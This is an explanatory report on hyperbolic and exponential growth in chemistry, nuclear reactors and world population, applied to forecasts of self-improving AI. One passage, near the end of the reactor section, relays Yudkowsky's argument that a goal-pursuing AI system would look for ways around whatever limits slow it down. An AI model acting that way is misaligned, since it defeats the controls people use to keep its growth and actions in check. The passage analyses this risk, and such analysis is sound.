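In 1986, Günter von Kiedrowski made the first molecule that could copy itself without enzymes. *Templates, autocatalysis and molecular replication* (Bag and von Kiedrowski, 1996) describes the experiment. A coupling chemical joined two three-base pieces of DNA, CCG and CGG, into CCGCGG. That sequence is its own complement, so a finished strand could line up another CCG and CGG for joining. The rate of this template-guided synthesis rose in proportion to the square root of the concentration of finished strands.

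The pieces also joined without a template, fast enough to hide the S-shaped curve that autocatalysis normally produces. The evidence for self-copying was that adding finished strands at the start sped up the reaction. A later version with a chemically modified piece did produce the S-shaped curve, and the early part of the curve followed a parabola.

Bag and von Kiedrowski argue that the power depends only on how strongly the molecules bind to each other. A faster joining reaction raises k but doesn't change the square root. Exponential growth would require a template holding two loose pieces to be more stable than a template paired with a finished copy. It is normally less stable, because one long strand binds better than two short ones.

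Strazewski (2019), in *The Beginning of Systems Chemistry*, recounts that Reza Ghadiri's group found the square-root law in self-copying peptides ten years after the DNA experiment. He also describes how von Kiedrowski's group avoided square-root growth in 1998. They fixed the templates to a solid surface, let the copies form, then released the copies and attached them elsewhere on the surface, where they could not pair up again. Keeping the copies apart made growth exponential without any improvement to the building blocks or the joining reaction.

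### Hypercycles and the search for hyperbolic growth

Eigen and Schuster proposed the hypercycle as a way for several kinds of self-copying molecule to survive together near the origin of life. Each kind helps the next one copy itself, and the last helps the first. Every copying step therefore involves two of the growing molecules, a template and a helper.

Suppose a hypercycle has n members in equal amounts, with the same constant k for each. Each member then has concentration x/n and grows at the rate k(x/n)². Adding up the n members gives

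x' = (k/n)x².

A loop of n members blows up at time n/(kx₀), so a longer loop delays the blowup, but the growth rate still scales with the square of the population. *Autocatalytic systems and recombination* (2020) confirms that populations in the classical three-member hypercycle can become unbounded in finite time.

Hyperbolic growth also gives an advantage to the population that starts larger. If two separate populations follow x' = kx², and one is half as efficient as the other but starts 2.5 times as large, the less efficient one blows up first. With exponential growth, the more efficient population would eventually overtake it. A better newcomer is therefore very unlikely to displace an established winner, which is why *Hypercycle*, a review of the theory, describes selection among hypercycles as happening once and for ever.

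If molecule 1 assembles molecule 2 from loose pieces, and molecule 2 assembles molecule 1, each grows at a rate proportional to the amount of the other, so the pair grows only exponentially. Hyperbolic growth requires a single step that needs two of the growing molecules at once, so that the growth rate rises with the square of their amount.

The best-known experiment on cooperating RNA, by Niles Lehman's group, used a ribozyme (an RNA molecule that acts as a catalyst) about 200 bases long from the bacterium *Azoarcus*. *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* describes how the chemists cut the ribozyme into two fragments in three different ways, giving three pairs. A ribozyme recognises the fragments it can join by a short tag, which is three bases long according to *Prebiotic RNA Network Formation*. The chemists changed the tags so that each assembled ribozyme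 was poor at joining its own fragments but good at joining those of the next pair, which linked the three pairs in a loop.

The team compared this loop with "selfish" RNAs, whose tags matched their own fragments. According to *Hypercycle*, the selfish RNAs grew faster when the two were kept separate, but the cooperative loop grew faster when they were mixed. The experiment is good evidence that RNA molecules can form a loop in which they help each other, and that such a loop can outgrow self-copying RNAs.

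*Hypercycle* classifies the ribozyme network as a collectively autocatalytic set, a group whose members produce one another, and not as a hypercycle. Each ribozyme assembles the next from inert fragments, without needing an existing copy of the next one as a template. With plenty of fragments, the network is therefore expected to grow exponentially, so it is not evidence of hyperbolic growth. The same reasoning applies to the RNA enzymes in *Self-Reproduction and Darwinian Evolution in Autocatalytic Chemical Reaction Systems*, which copy each other in pairs, each joining the two halves of its partner.

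None of these DNA, peptide or RNA experiments showed sustained hyperbolic growth. The iodate reaction comes closest, because its squared term dominates while iodide rises a few hundredfold, but then the iodate runs out. Even a true hypercycle would probably not stay hyperbolic for long, because each helper can work on only one template at a time. Once every helper is occupied, adding templates doesn't speed up growth. The growth rate is then proportional to the number of helpers alone, so the power falls from 2 to 1 even if ingredients are still plentiful.

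### A flow instead of a stock

In a closed vessel, A is a fixed stock. Chemists can replenish it with a stirred flow reactor, in which a solution containing A runs into a tank and an equal volume of the mixture runs out. The chemists Peter Gray and Stephen Scott analysed A + 2B → 3B in such a reactor in a series of papers in the 1980s. Let a₀ now be the concentration of A in the incoming solution, and r the fraction of the tank's volume that the flow replaces per unit of time. Then

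a' = r(a₀ − a) − kab² and b' = kab² − rb.

Adding the equations cancels the reaction terms and leaves (a + b)' = r(a₀ − a − b), so a + b settles at a₀. However strong the autocatalysis, b cannot remain above a₀. At steady state, the reaction makes B as fast as the outflow removes it, but no faster than A flows in, at rate ra₀.

Take k = 1, a₀ = 1 and r = 0.01. There is a stable plateau at b = 0.99 and a threshold at b = 0.01, below which the outflow removes B faster than the reaction makes it. The two ways of enlarging the supply have different effects:

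| Change to the inflow | Plateau of B | Production of B at the plateau |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| Twice the concentration of A | 1.99 | 0.0199 |
| Twice the flow rate | 0.98 | 0.0196 |

Doubling the concentration of A doubles the plateau. Doubling the flow rate doubles production but leaves the plateau almost unchanged, because the faster flow also carries away more B. If r exceeds 0.25, the flow flushes B out.

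The supply rate limits the production the reactor can sustain, but not the first surge, because the reaction can draw on the stock of A if the tank starts full. In this example production peaks at about 0.15, some fifteen times the rate at which A flows in, and then drops back to that rate. For growth to remain hyperbolic after the stock is gone, the inflow would have to increase in proportion to b². Compute is a replenished supply, since using a data centre heavily today does not reduce the work it can do tomorrow.

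The supply can also determine which growth law applies. Schuster (2018), in *Molecular evolution between chemistry and biology*, models molecules in a flow reactor that can copy themselves either alone or with help from other molecules. At low concentrations helpers are scarce, so copying alone dominates and the fittest type displaces the others. The types coexist and help one another only when the incoming solution is rich enough. In one example with two types, the formulas put this threshold at about 23 units of resource. Even at 200 units, only 64% of simulated runs that began with one molecule of each type ended in cooperation, because the outflow could remove one or both types by chance. When runs began with five molecules of each type, 99.9% ended in cooperation.

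Recycling can also replenish the raw material. In *Recycling and growth in early evolution and today*, Schuster considers a self-copying molecule that decays into waste, which an outside energy source turns back into raw material. The total amount of matter still limits the population, but copying can continue as long as the energy lasts.

He compares nitrogen and phosphorus, two elements that crops need. Until the early twentieth century, usable nitrogen came mainly from legumes and from guano, the droppings of seabirds. The Haber–Bosch process then let people make fertiliser from the nitrogen in the air, a practically inexhaustible reservoir, though it takes a lot of energy. Phosphorus has no such reservoir. New deposits of phosphate rock are becoming harder to find, and phosphate that washes into the sea is too dilute to recover affordably.

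## Power surges in nuclear reactors: a feedback that changes sign

The explosions and reactions described so far slowed down when heat leaked away, an ingredient ran short or copies interfered with each other. A power surge in a nuclear reactor can end with almost all the fuel unused, because the heat from the surge weakens the chain reaction. In some reactors, under some conditions, the heat strengthens the chain reaction instead.

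When a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it usually splits, releasing energy and two or three new neutrons. Some of these split other nuclei, while others escape or end up in material that doesn't split. The multiplication factor k is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous one. The reaction sustains itself if each fission produces, on average, at least one neutron that causes another fission, according to *Reactor Theory (Nuclear Parameters)*, a US Department of Energy training text.

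If a generation takes a time l, the number of neutrons n follows

n' = (k − 1)n / l.

If k is constant, the number of neutrons grows at a rate proportional to its size, so for k above 1 the growth is exponential and never reaches infinity in finite time, but it can still be very fast. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives an example with k = 1.012 and a generation time of 60 millionths of a second. Neutrons multiply 7.4-fold in a hundredth of a second and 485 million-fold in a tenth. After one second the factor would be 7 × 10⁸⁶, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

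### Delayed neutrons

Reactors are controllable because a few neutrons arrive late. In uranium-235, 0.65% of neutrons come from the later decay of fission fragments and not from fission itself. DOE's *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons* sorts these fragments into six groups, with half-lives from 0.23 to 55.7 seconds. In the worked example in DOE's *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)* (1993), a generation takes 50 millionths of a second for a prompt neutron, one that emerges at the moment of fission, and 12.5 seconds for a delayed one. The average is

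0.9935 × 0.00005 s + 0.0065 × 12.5 s = 0.0813 s,

about 1,600 times the prompt figure.

The first reactor, built by Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago, depended on delayed neutrons to keep its power from rising too fast to control. Yudkowsky (2013) recounts in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that on 2 December 1942 Fermi had a control rod pulled out until k was 1.0006. The neutron level then doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, rising about 16,000-fold before the team shut the reactor down. If all the neutrons had been prompt, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k, and the whole rise would have taken 1.4 seconds.

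Growth stays slow only while the chain reaction depends on delayed neutrons. Once k exceeds 1 by more than the delayed fraction, prompt neutrons can multiply on their own, and the reactor is "prompt critical". Engineers call the excess over 1 reactivity and measure it in dollars, with one dollar equal to the delayed fraction. In the IAEA's example, the reactivity is 1.71 dollars. Subtracting the delayed fraction leaves a prompt excess of 0.005, so the power doubles about every 8 milliseconds. The excess over 1 is twenty times that of Fermi's pile, but the power grows more than ten thousand times as fast.

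The average generation time is much the same on both sides of that line, but above it the fast part of the feedback is strong enough to sustain the reaction alone. Similarly, in Ichida's equations with a fading memory, a positive average delay did not prevent blowup when some of the feedback returned almost at once. The step from a controllable reactor to a prompt critical one also depends on the fuel. In plutonium-239 only 0.21% of neutrons are delayed, so the step is a third as large as in uranium-235.

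### A surge that switches itself off

The standard account of a surge past prompt critical is the Nordheim–Fuchs model. Let E be the energy released since the surge began, so that the power is E'. Delayed neutrons arrive too late to matter, and the power starts to grow at a rate a, which is the prompt excess divided by the prompt generation time. The energy heats the fuel, and in a suitable fuel heating lowers k. If each unit of energy lowers the growth rate by b, then

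E'' = (a − bE)E'.

The right-hand side is the rate of change of aE − bE²/2. Integrating both sides therefore gives

E' = aE − bE²/2,

if we ignore the tiny power at the start. This is exactly logistic growth, with a ceiling at 2a/b.

The ceiling applies to the energy, while the power rises to a peak of a²/2b and then falls. The peak comes when E reaches a/b, where the heating has just cancelled the prompt excess. The many neutrons in the core at that moment keep causing fissions as their numbers decline, so the surge releases as much energy after the peak as before it.

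Halving b here only doubles the peak power and the total energy. In an earlier example, which had the same brake but a growth rate proportional to x², it squared the factor by which x rose.

Both a and b are inversely proportional to the generation time, so the generation time cancels out of the ceiling. A shorter one makes the surge faster and its peak higher but doesn't change how much energy it releases. IAEA's *TRIGA Reactor Characteristics* notes this for two fuels, with prompt neutron lifetimes of 19 and 39 millionths of a second. For the same reactivity and temperature feedback, the fuel with the shorter lifetime reaches a higher peak power but releases no more energy and gets no hotter.

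If heating raises k instead, the sign of b reverses and the equation becomes E' = aE + cE²/2, with c positive. From a starting value E₀ it blows up at

t* = (1/a) ln[1 + 2a/(cE₀)].

The table uses a = 1, E₀ = 1 and a feedback strength of 0.002 in both directions, so the logistic ceiling is 1,000.

| Time | E if heating lowers k | E with no feedback | E if heating raises k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19.7 | 20.1 | 20.5 |
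| 5 | 129 | 148 | 174 |
| 6 | 288 | 403 | 675 |
| 6.9 | 498 | 992 | About 110,000 |
| Later | Levels off at 1,000 | Grows exponentially | Infinite at t = 6.91 |

After power has risen twentyfold, the two feedbacks have separated the curves by only 4%. In slightly noisy data, all three would look exponential, and an observer could not tell which one was about to level off.

### A reactor built to pulse

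In the 1950s the US company General Atomics designed the TRIGA, a small research reactor that operators can deliberately take past prompt critical. They first hold it at a steady 10 to 300 watts. Compressed air then shoots a control rod out of the core in about a tenth of a second.

The IAEA text reproduces the record of one such pulse, from 9 January 2003. The rod added 1.994 dollars of reactivity. Power peaked at 523 megawatts, at least a million times its usual starting level, and stayed above half its peak for 21.7 milliseconds. The pulse released 12.55 megajoules, as much energy as a TRIGA running steadily at 250 kilowatts produces in 50 seconds. The fuel temperature peaked at 259 °C.

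The model fits this record well. At its fastest, the power grew by a factor of 2.718 every 6.38 milliseconds. From that rate and the peak power, the model predicts a pulse width of 22.5 milliseconds and an energy of 13.3 megajoules, both within 7% of the measurements. Its assumptions are more likely to fail in larger pulses. Its faults include treating the fuel's heat capacity and temperature feedback as constant and ignoring delayed neutrons (Ravnik 2026, *Reactor Physics of Pulsing*). Vavtar and Snoj (2021), in *Evaluation of Approximations in Reactor Pulse*, built a simulation without these simplifications and found that the simple models overstate the peak power and understate the total energy and the width.

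Fuel depletion plays no part in this. At the IAEA's rate of 1.25 grams of uranium-235 per megawatt-day, the 2003 pulse used up about 0.2 milligrams, from a core that needs about two kilograms to run. The limit set by the fuel supply is more than ten million times higher than the limit set by the feedback.

The feedback comes from the fuel, a solid mixture of uranium and zirconium hydride. The hydrogen in the hydride slows neutrons down, which makes them more likely to split uranium-235. In hot fuel the hydrogen atoms vibrate more, and a passing neutron can pick up energy from them. The faster neutron is more likely to leave the fuel before a uranium nucleus absorbs it. Because the hydrogen is in the same solid as the uranium, it heats up as the fissions occur. A warming of about 70 °C cancels one dollar of reactivity. The TRIGA at Mainz in Germany normally runs at 100 kilowatts. According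 to *TRIGA-SPEC* (2008), it can pulse to 250 megawatts for 30 milliseconds and then return to normal operation on its own within a fraction of a second.

A brake of this kind ends every surge, but a big enough surge can damage the fuel first. The total energy is proportional to the prompt excess, and the peak power to its square. A safety analysis on the website of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, therefore uses the model to calculate the largest pulse that keeps the fuel below 1,100 °C. TRIGA fuel has a wide margin. The IAEA text reports routine pulses of 4 dollars, reaching 5,000 megawatts, up to twelve times an hour. In tests on cores with aluminium–uranium fuel plates, a pulse of about 2.40 dollars damaged the plates and one of 3.60 dollars violently destroyed the core.

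The braking effect lasts only while the fuel is hot. Ravnik explains that a large pulse heats the fuel so much that the chain reaction can no longer sustain itself, but as the fuel cools, k rises again and the power would return. Operators prevent this by putting the rods back in, typically about five seconds after the pulse.

### Chernobyl

The RBMK-1000 reactors at Chernobyl slowed their neutrons with graphite and cooled their fuel with boiling water. Water absorbs some neutrons, so when more of it turned to steam, more neutrons could be left to cause fission. A rise in power made more steam, which could then raise the power further.

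The sign of the steam effect depended on the state of the core. IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) cites post-accident calculations in which a total loss of coolant lowered reactivity in a core of fresh fuel, but raised it by 4 to 5 dollars in a core that had settled into its normal refuelling cycle. Designers had allowed operators to remove fixed neutron absorbers as the fuel aged. Removing them made the steam effect more positive and very sensitive to the position of the control rods. Other effects of heating still outweighed it in normal operation, so the net feedback on power stayed negative. The design documents described the steam effect itself as negative.

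Early on 26 April 1986, the operators of Unit 4 were preparing a turbine test with the reactor producing about 200 megawatts of heat. They had withdrawn many control rods to make up for a build-up of xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons. Only six to eight rods were in use, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl*. In that state the steam effect outweighed the others, so the net feedback became positive. When the test began, four of the eight cooling pumps slowed and the steam content rose.

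The emergency shutdown made things worse. The control rods took 18 seconds to enter fully, and each had a graphite section below its absorber. As a fully withdrawn rod started down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the channel, which at first increased reactivity there. The IAEA report judges that the shutdown "may well have been the decisive contributory factor". Nuclear Engineering International describes a continuing debate over whether the shutdown or the slowing pumps set off the surge, and adds that the result would have been the same either way. Estimates of the peak range from 140 to 400 times full power. The fuel disintegrated, and the surge ended when the reactor was destroyed.

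Even in an indestructible core, power would not have become infinite in finite time as the blowup equation predicts, because steam stops adding reactivity once no liquid water is left. Past that point, the excess reactivity would have stayed constant at 4 to 5 dollars, and power would have grown exponentially. But the reactor was destroyed anyway, since a limit that took effect only beyond what the fuel could withstand could not protect it.

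Criterion 11 of the NRC's *10 CFR 50 App A* requires US power reactors to be designed so that, across the power operating range, the net effect of prompt feedback tends to compensate for a rapid increase in reactivity.

### The chain reaction as a picture of self-improving AI

Yudkowsky recounts the story of Fermi's pile to ask how much further improvement an AI system gets by reinvesting an improvement in itself. He treats this return as a counterpart of k and sketches three cases. If k is below 1, self-improvement dies out. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the world economy, and people have some time to react. If what he calls "prompt" k is much greater than 1, an AI reinvests its gains over short periods without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories, and its abilities grow explosively. He explains in a footnote that he is not arguing by analogy and uses the pile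 only as a simple process to start from.

In Burtsev's model of AI research, the ratio R plays the role of k, and gains amplify themselves only if R exceeds 1. The generation time corresponds to the time needed to build and test a successor. As in a reactor, a single average for this time can mislead. If better software alone can sustain growth, the years it takes to build a chip factory restrain AI progress no more than delayed neutrons restrain a reactor past prompt critical. If software alone falls just short, the pace depends on how quickly chip factories can be built.

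The pile is a poor model of blowup, however, because adding neutrons to it left k unchanged. In AI models that blow up, progress raises its own growth rate, so a closer match is a reactor in which heating raises k. A comparison with reactors therefore has to establish the sign and size of b for AI research as well as the value of k. Engineers know b before they pulse a TRIGA, and General Atomics chose a fuel that makes it large and positive, so heating sharply lowers k. AI research may not have a positive b. It would rise if ideas got harder to find and fall, perhaps below zero, if AI researchers got cheaper. The sign can also change, as it did at Chernobyl. A feedback that slows growth while people do most of the research could speed it up once AI systems do it.

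*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says the 1942 experiment was safe because Fermi understood the physics. It also says that he could have been wrong, and that the pile would have contaminated Chicago if some unknown effect had raised k from 1.0006 to 1.02 as the neutron level climbed, before anyone could drop in the emergency cadmium.

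Another difference, which Yudkowsky names in the 2013 report, is that a heap of uranium does not try to push a control rod back out. An AI system that pursues a goal, or a company that wants faster research, has a reason to look for ways around whatever is slowing it down. Deliberate effort can therefore weaken a limiting term in AI research, which never happens to the hydrogen in a TRIGA's fuel.

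## World population and the predicted infinity of November 2026

In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They calculated that the human population would become infinite on that date if it kept growing as it had for the previous two thousand years. The date has now passed, and the population is around 8.3 billion (DeGeurin 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*).

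### A growth rate that rises with population

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population down, because animals compete for food and attract predators. Von Foerster's team argued that people are different because they communicate. A large population can cooperate as if it were one player in a game against nature, so growth per person might rise with numbers. Let N be the population and a its growth rate per person, births minus deaths. They tried

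a = a₀N^(1/k),

where a₀ and k are constants. Since N' = aN, this gives

N' = a₀N^(1+1/k),

which is the power law from the start of this report with exponent p = 1 + 1/k. The solution is

N = K / (t* − t)^k,

where K is another constant and t* is the blowup date.

They then collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and chose the three constants that fitted best. The exponent k was 0.990 ± 0.009, which makes p about 2.01. K was 179 billion, and t* was 2026.87 ± 5.50. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. Because k is close to 1, the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left, and each doubling takes half the remaining time.

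The predicted date would also have been fairly stable over time. The team estimated that Charlemagne could have used the population data of his time to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

The choice of 13 November was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that it was von Foerster's birthday. The fitted value falls in mid-November, but with an uncertainty of five and a half years either way.

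### Thirty good years

The table compares the 1960 curve with the population figures that the economist Michael Kremer compiled for *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993). Populations are in billions, and growth is the average yearly rate over the following ten years.

| Year | Population on the curve | Actual population | Growth on the curve | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
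| 1950 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 3.2% | Under 1.7% |

The last growth figure is based on Statistics Times' *World population*, which puts the largest yearly increase in history at about 93.7 million people, in 1990. The predicted curve was rising by 139 million a year by then.

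For three decades, the world's population was larger than forecast. Willms noted in a 2010 talk, *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, that this was still true in 1994, halfway between the forecast's publication and the predicted date. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to falter around 1993. The gap then grew quickly. The predicted population passed 8.3 billion in 2004 and had reached 76 billion by the middle of 2024, when the real population was 8.2 billion.

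The growth rate fell below the formula's prediction before the population did. It peaked at 2.28% in 1963, according to Statistics Times, and on Kremer's figures it was clearly below the curve in the 1980s. But by 1970 the population was about 12% above the curve, and the curve took more than twenty years to reach it. Anyone who checked only the size of the population would have thought the formula sound for at least a decade after growth stopped accelerating.

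According to Hart (2026), in *News just in*, the world population took 121 years to grow from one billion to two billion, and another 48 years to reach four billion, in 1974. On a hyperbolic path, the next doubling, to eight billion, would have taken about 24 years, but it took 48.

### Space, biology and choice

Several limits would have prevented an infinite population, and they lay at very different distances.

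The paper's most famous line predicted that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but be "squeezed to death". But lack of space would limit growth only very late in the curve. Based on the team's figure for the Earth's land area, it reaches one person per square metre about eleven hours before it reaches infinity.

Human biology would have limited growth sooner. Roughly a quarter of all people are women of childbearing age, so even if every one of them had a baby every year and nobody died, the population could grow by only about 25% a year. The curve's growth rate passes 25% in late 2022, when the predicted population is about 46 billion. This limit alone would have prevented the infinity, but only after the population had grown to fifteen times its 1960 level.

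A lack of food did not stop the growth either. Hunger still affects hundreds of millions of people, but Hart cites a UN estimate that the world wastes more than a billion meals a day.

The population left the curve because people had fewer children. In 1960 women had about five children on average, and there were 32 births a year per thousand people. Hart gives today's figures as 2.2 children and 16 births. Some governments, China's most of all, pushed hard for smaller families, but birth rates also fell in countries without such pressure. Falling birth rates began to limit growth when there were three or four billion people, far below the limits that space and biology would have set.

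The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives an 80% probability that the population will peak this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier, and attributes the change to rapid falls in fertility in populous countries. It expects a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. A newer paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick puts the peak in 2056, according to Aris's *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026). The economists think global fertility has probably already dropped below the level needed to replace each generation. Their paper says this has never happened before, "not in wars or pandemics" (quoted in IFLScience, *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?*, 2026).

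Even on that estimate, the population keeps growing for thirty years after fertility falls below replacement, because the large generations already born have not yet had children. The growth rate peaked in 1963, but the population has since grown from about 3 billion to 8.3 billion.

Cohen says that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". That is true of the equation but less fair to the paper, which ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population at a chosen level by controlling fertility. According to the paper, this would have meant halving the 1960 birth rate and reducing the average family to a little over two children. Both figures have since fallen close to those levels. But von Foerster and his colleagues had in mind legislation and heavy taxes on large families, and they expected the task to be extraordinarily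 difficult.

*Science* marked the anniversary with an essay by Javier Birchenall, "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark". In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) credits the essay with capturing the model's originality, early successes and eventual failure, but thinks it misses the joke. Von Foerster had helped Rocha early in Rocha's career and discussed the paper with him. In Rocha's account, von Foerster wanted people to act on population growth before finite resources limited it. Rocha also sees a broader point in the paper, that past data are a poor guide to systems that adapt and regulate themselves.

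### People make ideas, and ideas feed people

The 1960 paper offered little explanation of why growth should speed up with numbers. Kremer supplied one, with two links.

The first runs from people to ideas. An invention costs the same to make however many people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. Let Z be the level of technology and g the research productivity of one person. Then

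Z'/Z = gN.

The second link is the effect of technology on population. Land is fixed, so extra workers add less and less to the harvest, and income per head is proportional to Z/N^s, where Z is the level of technology, N is the population and s is the share of output that goes to land. Kremer considers one-third a generous estimate for s. For most of history, people had more surviving children whenever income rose above some basic level, until population growth pushed it back down. If income is constant, N^s is proportional to Z, so with s = 1/3 the population is proportional to Z³, and doubling technology supports eight times as many people at the same standard of living.

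Together the links give

N'/N = (1/s) Z'/Z = (g/s)N,

and therefore N' = (g/s)N², which blows up.

Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. Across 37 periods, the yearly growth rate rose by 0.52 percentage points for each additional billion people, almost the same increase as on the 1960 curve. He also found that, among societies that had no contact with one another, those with larger initial populations had faster technological change.

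Kremer argues that the world as a whole invents faster as its population grows, even though China and India were populous for centuries without leading the world in research. In comparisons between countries, he says, incomes and institutions can matter more than population. A small country such as Belgium can be rich by using technology that others invented.

It might also seem that the loop would fail if new ideas got harder to find. Kremer considers a version, due to the economist Charles Jones, in which Z' = gNZ^φ with φ below 1. At φ = 0 each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. But Z is still tied to the cube root of N, so the population grows as

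N' = cN^(5/3),

with c a constant. The exponent falls from 2 to 5/3, and since that is above 1, the equation still blows up.

The second link failed because population takes time to adjust to technology, whereas the equation for N assumes that it adjusts at once. As technology sped up, births could no longer keep pace, and income per head began to rise. Extra income leads to more surviving children at low incomes but fewer at high incomes. Kremer lists several possible reasons for this reversal, including longer education and the higher wages that parents give up when they spend time on children. Better technology then slows population growth, a change of sign like the one in a reactor whose fuel heats up. In Kremer's model, growth itself causes this change, because technology eventually advances faster than any population can multiply.

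In Jones's version, technological growth still depends on population. If population grows at a steady rate n, technology settles into exponential growth at the rate n/(1 − φ). If population shrinks by a steady percentage each year, the total amount of research people will ever do is finite, and technology levels off.

### What the fit could not show

The limiting term was almost invisible in the data because its strength depends on income per head, which barely changed for most of the two thousand years. A curve fitted to population alone could not reveal an effect that would appear only once people became richer. By 1960 there was evidence of this effect in the records of particular countries, but it was hidden in the world total. Birth rates in much of Western Europe had fallen since the nineteenth century as incomes rose, although the post-war baby boom had partly reversed this.

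The growing precision of the forecast was also misleading. The error in the predicted date shrinks from 300 years for a forecast made in Charlemagne's time to 30 years for one made in Napoleon's, but only because a longer record gives better estimates of the equation's constants. The date at which the equation reaches infinity can be known precisely even if the population will never come near it.

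The fit was also less close than it sounds. Kremer's figures put the population in AD 1 at 170 million, but the curve gives 95 million. In his figures, the population did not grow at all between 200 and 400, and it fell slightly between 1200 and 1400, the period of the Mongol invasions and the Black Death. Estimates of ancient populations differ so much that a curve can match one set to within 7% and be off by nearly half from another.

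A more flexible equation can fit the slowdown in population growth but does not predict it. In *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, Zaccone and Trachenko (2025) make the growth rate proportional to e^(Ky), where y is the population relative to its size at the start of the period. Growth accelerates and the solution blows up if K is positive, while growth slows if K is negative. They can match all of the past 12,000 years, but only by changing K along the way, most recently from 0.072 to −0.032 around 1970. Nothing in the equation determines when K changes sign.

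Its extrapolations are no more reliable than those of the 1960 formula. With the earlier value of K, blowup could come as early as 2053, twenty-seven years after von Foerster's date. The curve that best fits the years since 1970 reaches 73.9 billion people in 2260, seven times the UN's expected peak, and Zaccone and Trachenko call that number clearly unsustainable. In another scenario, they assume that a global crisis suddenly reduces the carrying capacity to two billion, and under the equation the population then halves by 2064. That decline results from the assumed capacity and not from any trend in the recent data.

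Curves fitted to AI progress have the same weakness as the population curve. To find the term that limits population growth, a forecaster in 1960 would have had to examine each link in the feedback loop separately and ask what could weaken it.

### Whether AI could restore the loop

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in 2019 that AI might replace the link between economic output and the number of inventors, which broke when fertility fell. The growth of the world economy also stopped accelerating around 1960, and he attributes this to population. In a farming economy, more output meant more food, more people and so more inventors. Industrial economies instead turned extra output into machines such as tractors, which can replace farm workers but cannot invent anything, so more output no longer automatically meant more researchers. A richer society could still send more people to university,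 but only from a population that was no longer growing hyperbolically.

If AI systems can do research, money can again buy more researchers. More output pays for more computers, which run more AI researchers, whose discoveries raise output further. Alexander expected some other bottleneck to stop this feedback loop eventually, but thought that things could get very strange first.

The historical record supports only part of the argument. Kremer's results are evidence that more researchers produce faster progress, but not that AI systems can replace people in every part of research. If some essential part still needs humans, the size of the human population continues to limit overall progress. AI systems also need computers, and chip factories take years to build, though a child takes much longer to grow up.

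Population growth slowed because parents chose to have fewer children as they grew richer, and this may have no direct counterpart in AI. A company that grows richer from AI research has an obvious reason to run more AI researchers. AI growth could still slow if societies spent the proceeds on other things, or if governments restricted the research. Such restrictions would be closer to the controls that von Foerster's team proposed than to the choices parents made.

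There is also a mathematical reason why an AI loop could be weaker than the old one. Suppose the number of researchers is proportional to Z^m. Putting this into Jones's version of the first link gives

Z' = cZ^(m+φ),

which blows up only if m + φ is above 1. In Kremer's farming economy m was 3, because a doubling of technology fed eight times as many people. The loop could therefore survive ideas getting much harder to find, and would have blown up for any φ above −2.

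Suppose an improvement in AI software halves the computing needed to run each AI researcher. The same computers can then run twice as many researchers, so m is 1 and blowup requires φ to be above zero. If φ = 0, meaning each invention adds a fixed amount, the AI loop grows only exponentially, while the farming economy blows up. If the extra output also pays for more computers, m is larger and the blowup condition is easier to meet.

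## AI software research on fixed compute: diminishing returns and ceilings

A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress from better software alone, while compute (the computing power used to train and run AI systems and test research ideas) stays fixed. Better software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, but researchers find the easy improvements first, and later ones take more work. Progress speeds up only if the first effect is stronger than the second.

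### The standard equation

Economists model research with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995, a more general form of the link between people and ideas in the population model. Let A be software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a fixed amount of compute yields, and let R be research effort. Then

A' = δR^λ A^(1−β),

where δ, λ and β are positive constants. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. With λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but with λ = 0.6 they are only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them try the same things. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If effort stays constant, the percentage growth rate of A falls by a factor of 2^β each time A doubles.

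If AI systems do all the research, effort is proportional to the number of AI researchers that the compute C can run. Setting R = CA gives

A' = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

This is the power law x' = kx^p with p = 1 + λ − β. It blows up if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1. A larger C raises k, which makes any blowup happen sooner, but it does not change p, so a bigger data centre cannot cause a blowup if r is 1 or less.

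When research effort grows at a steady percentage rate, software efficiency A settles into growth at r times that rate, so r is also the number of times A doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

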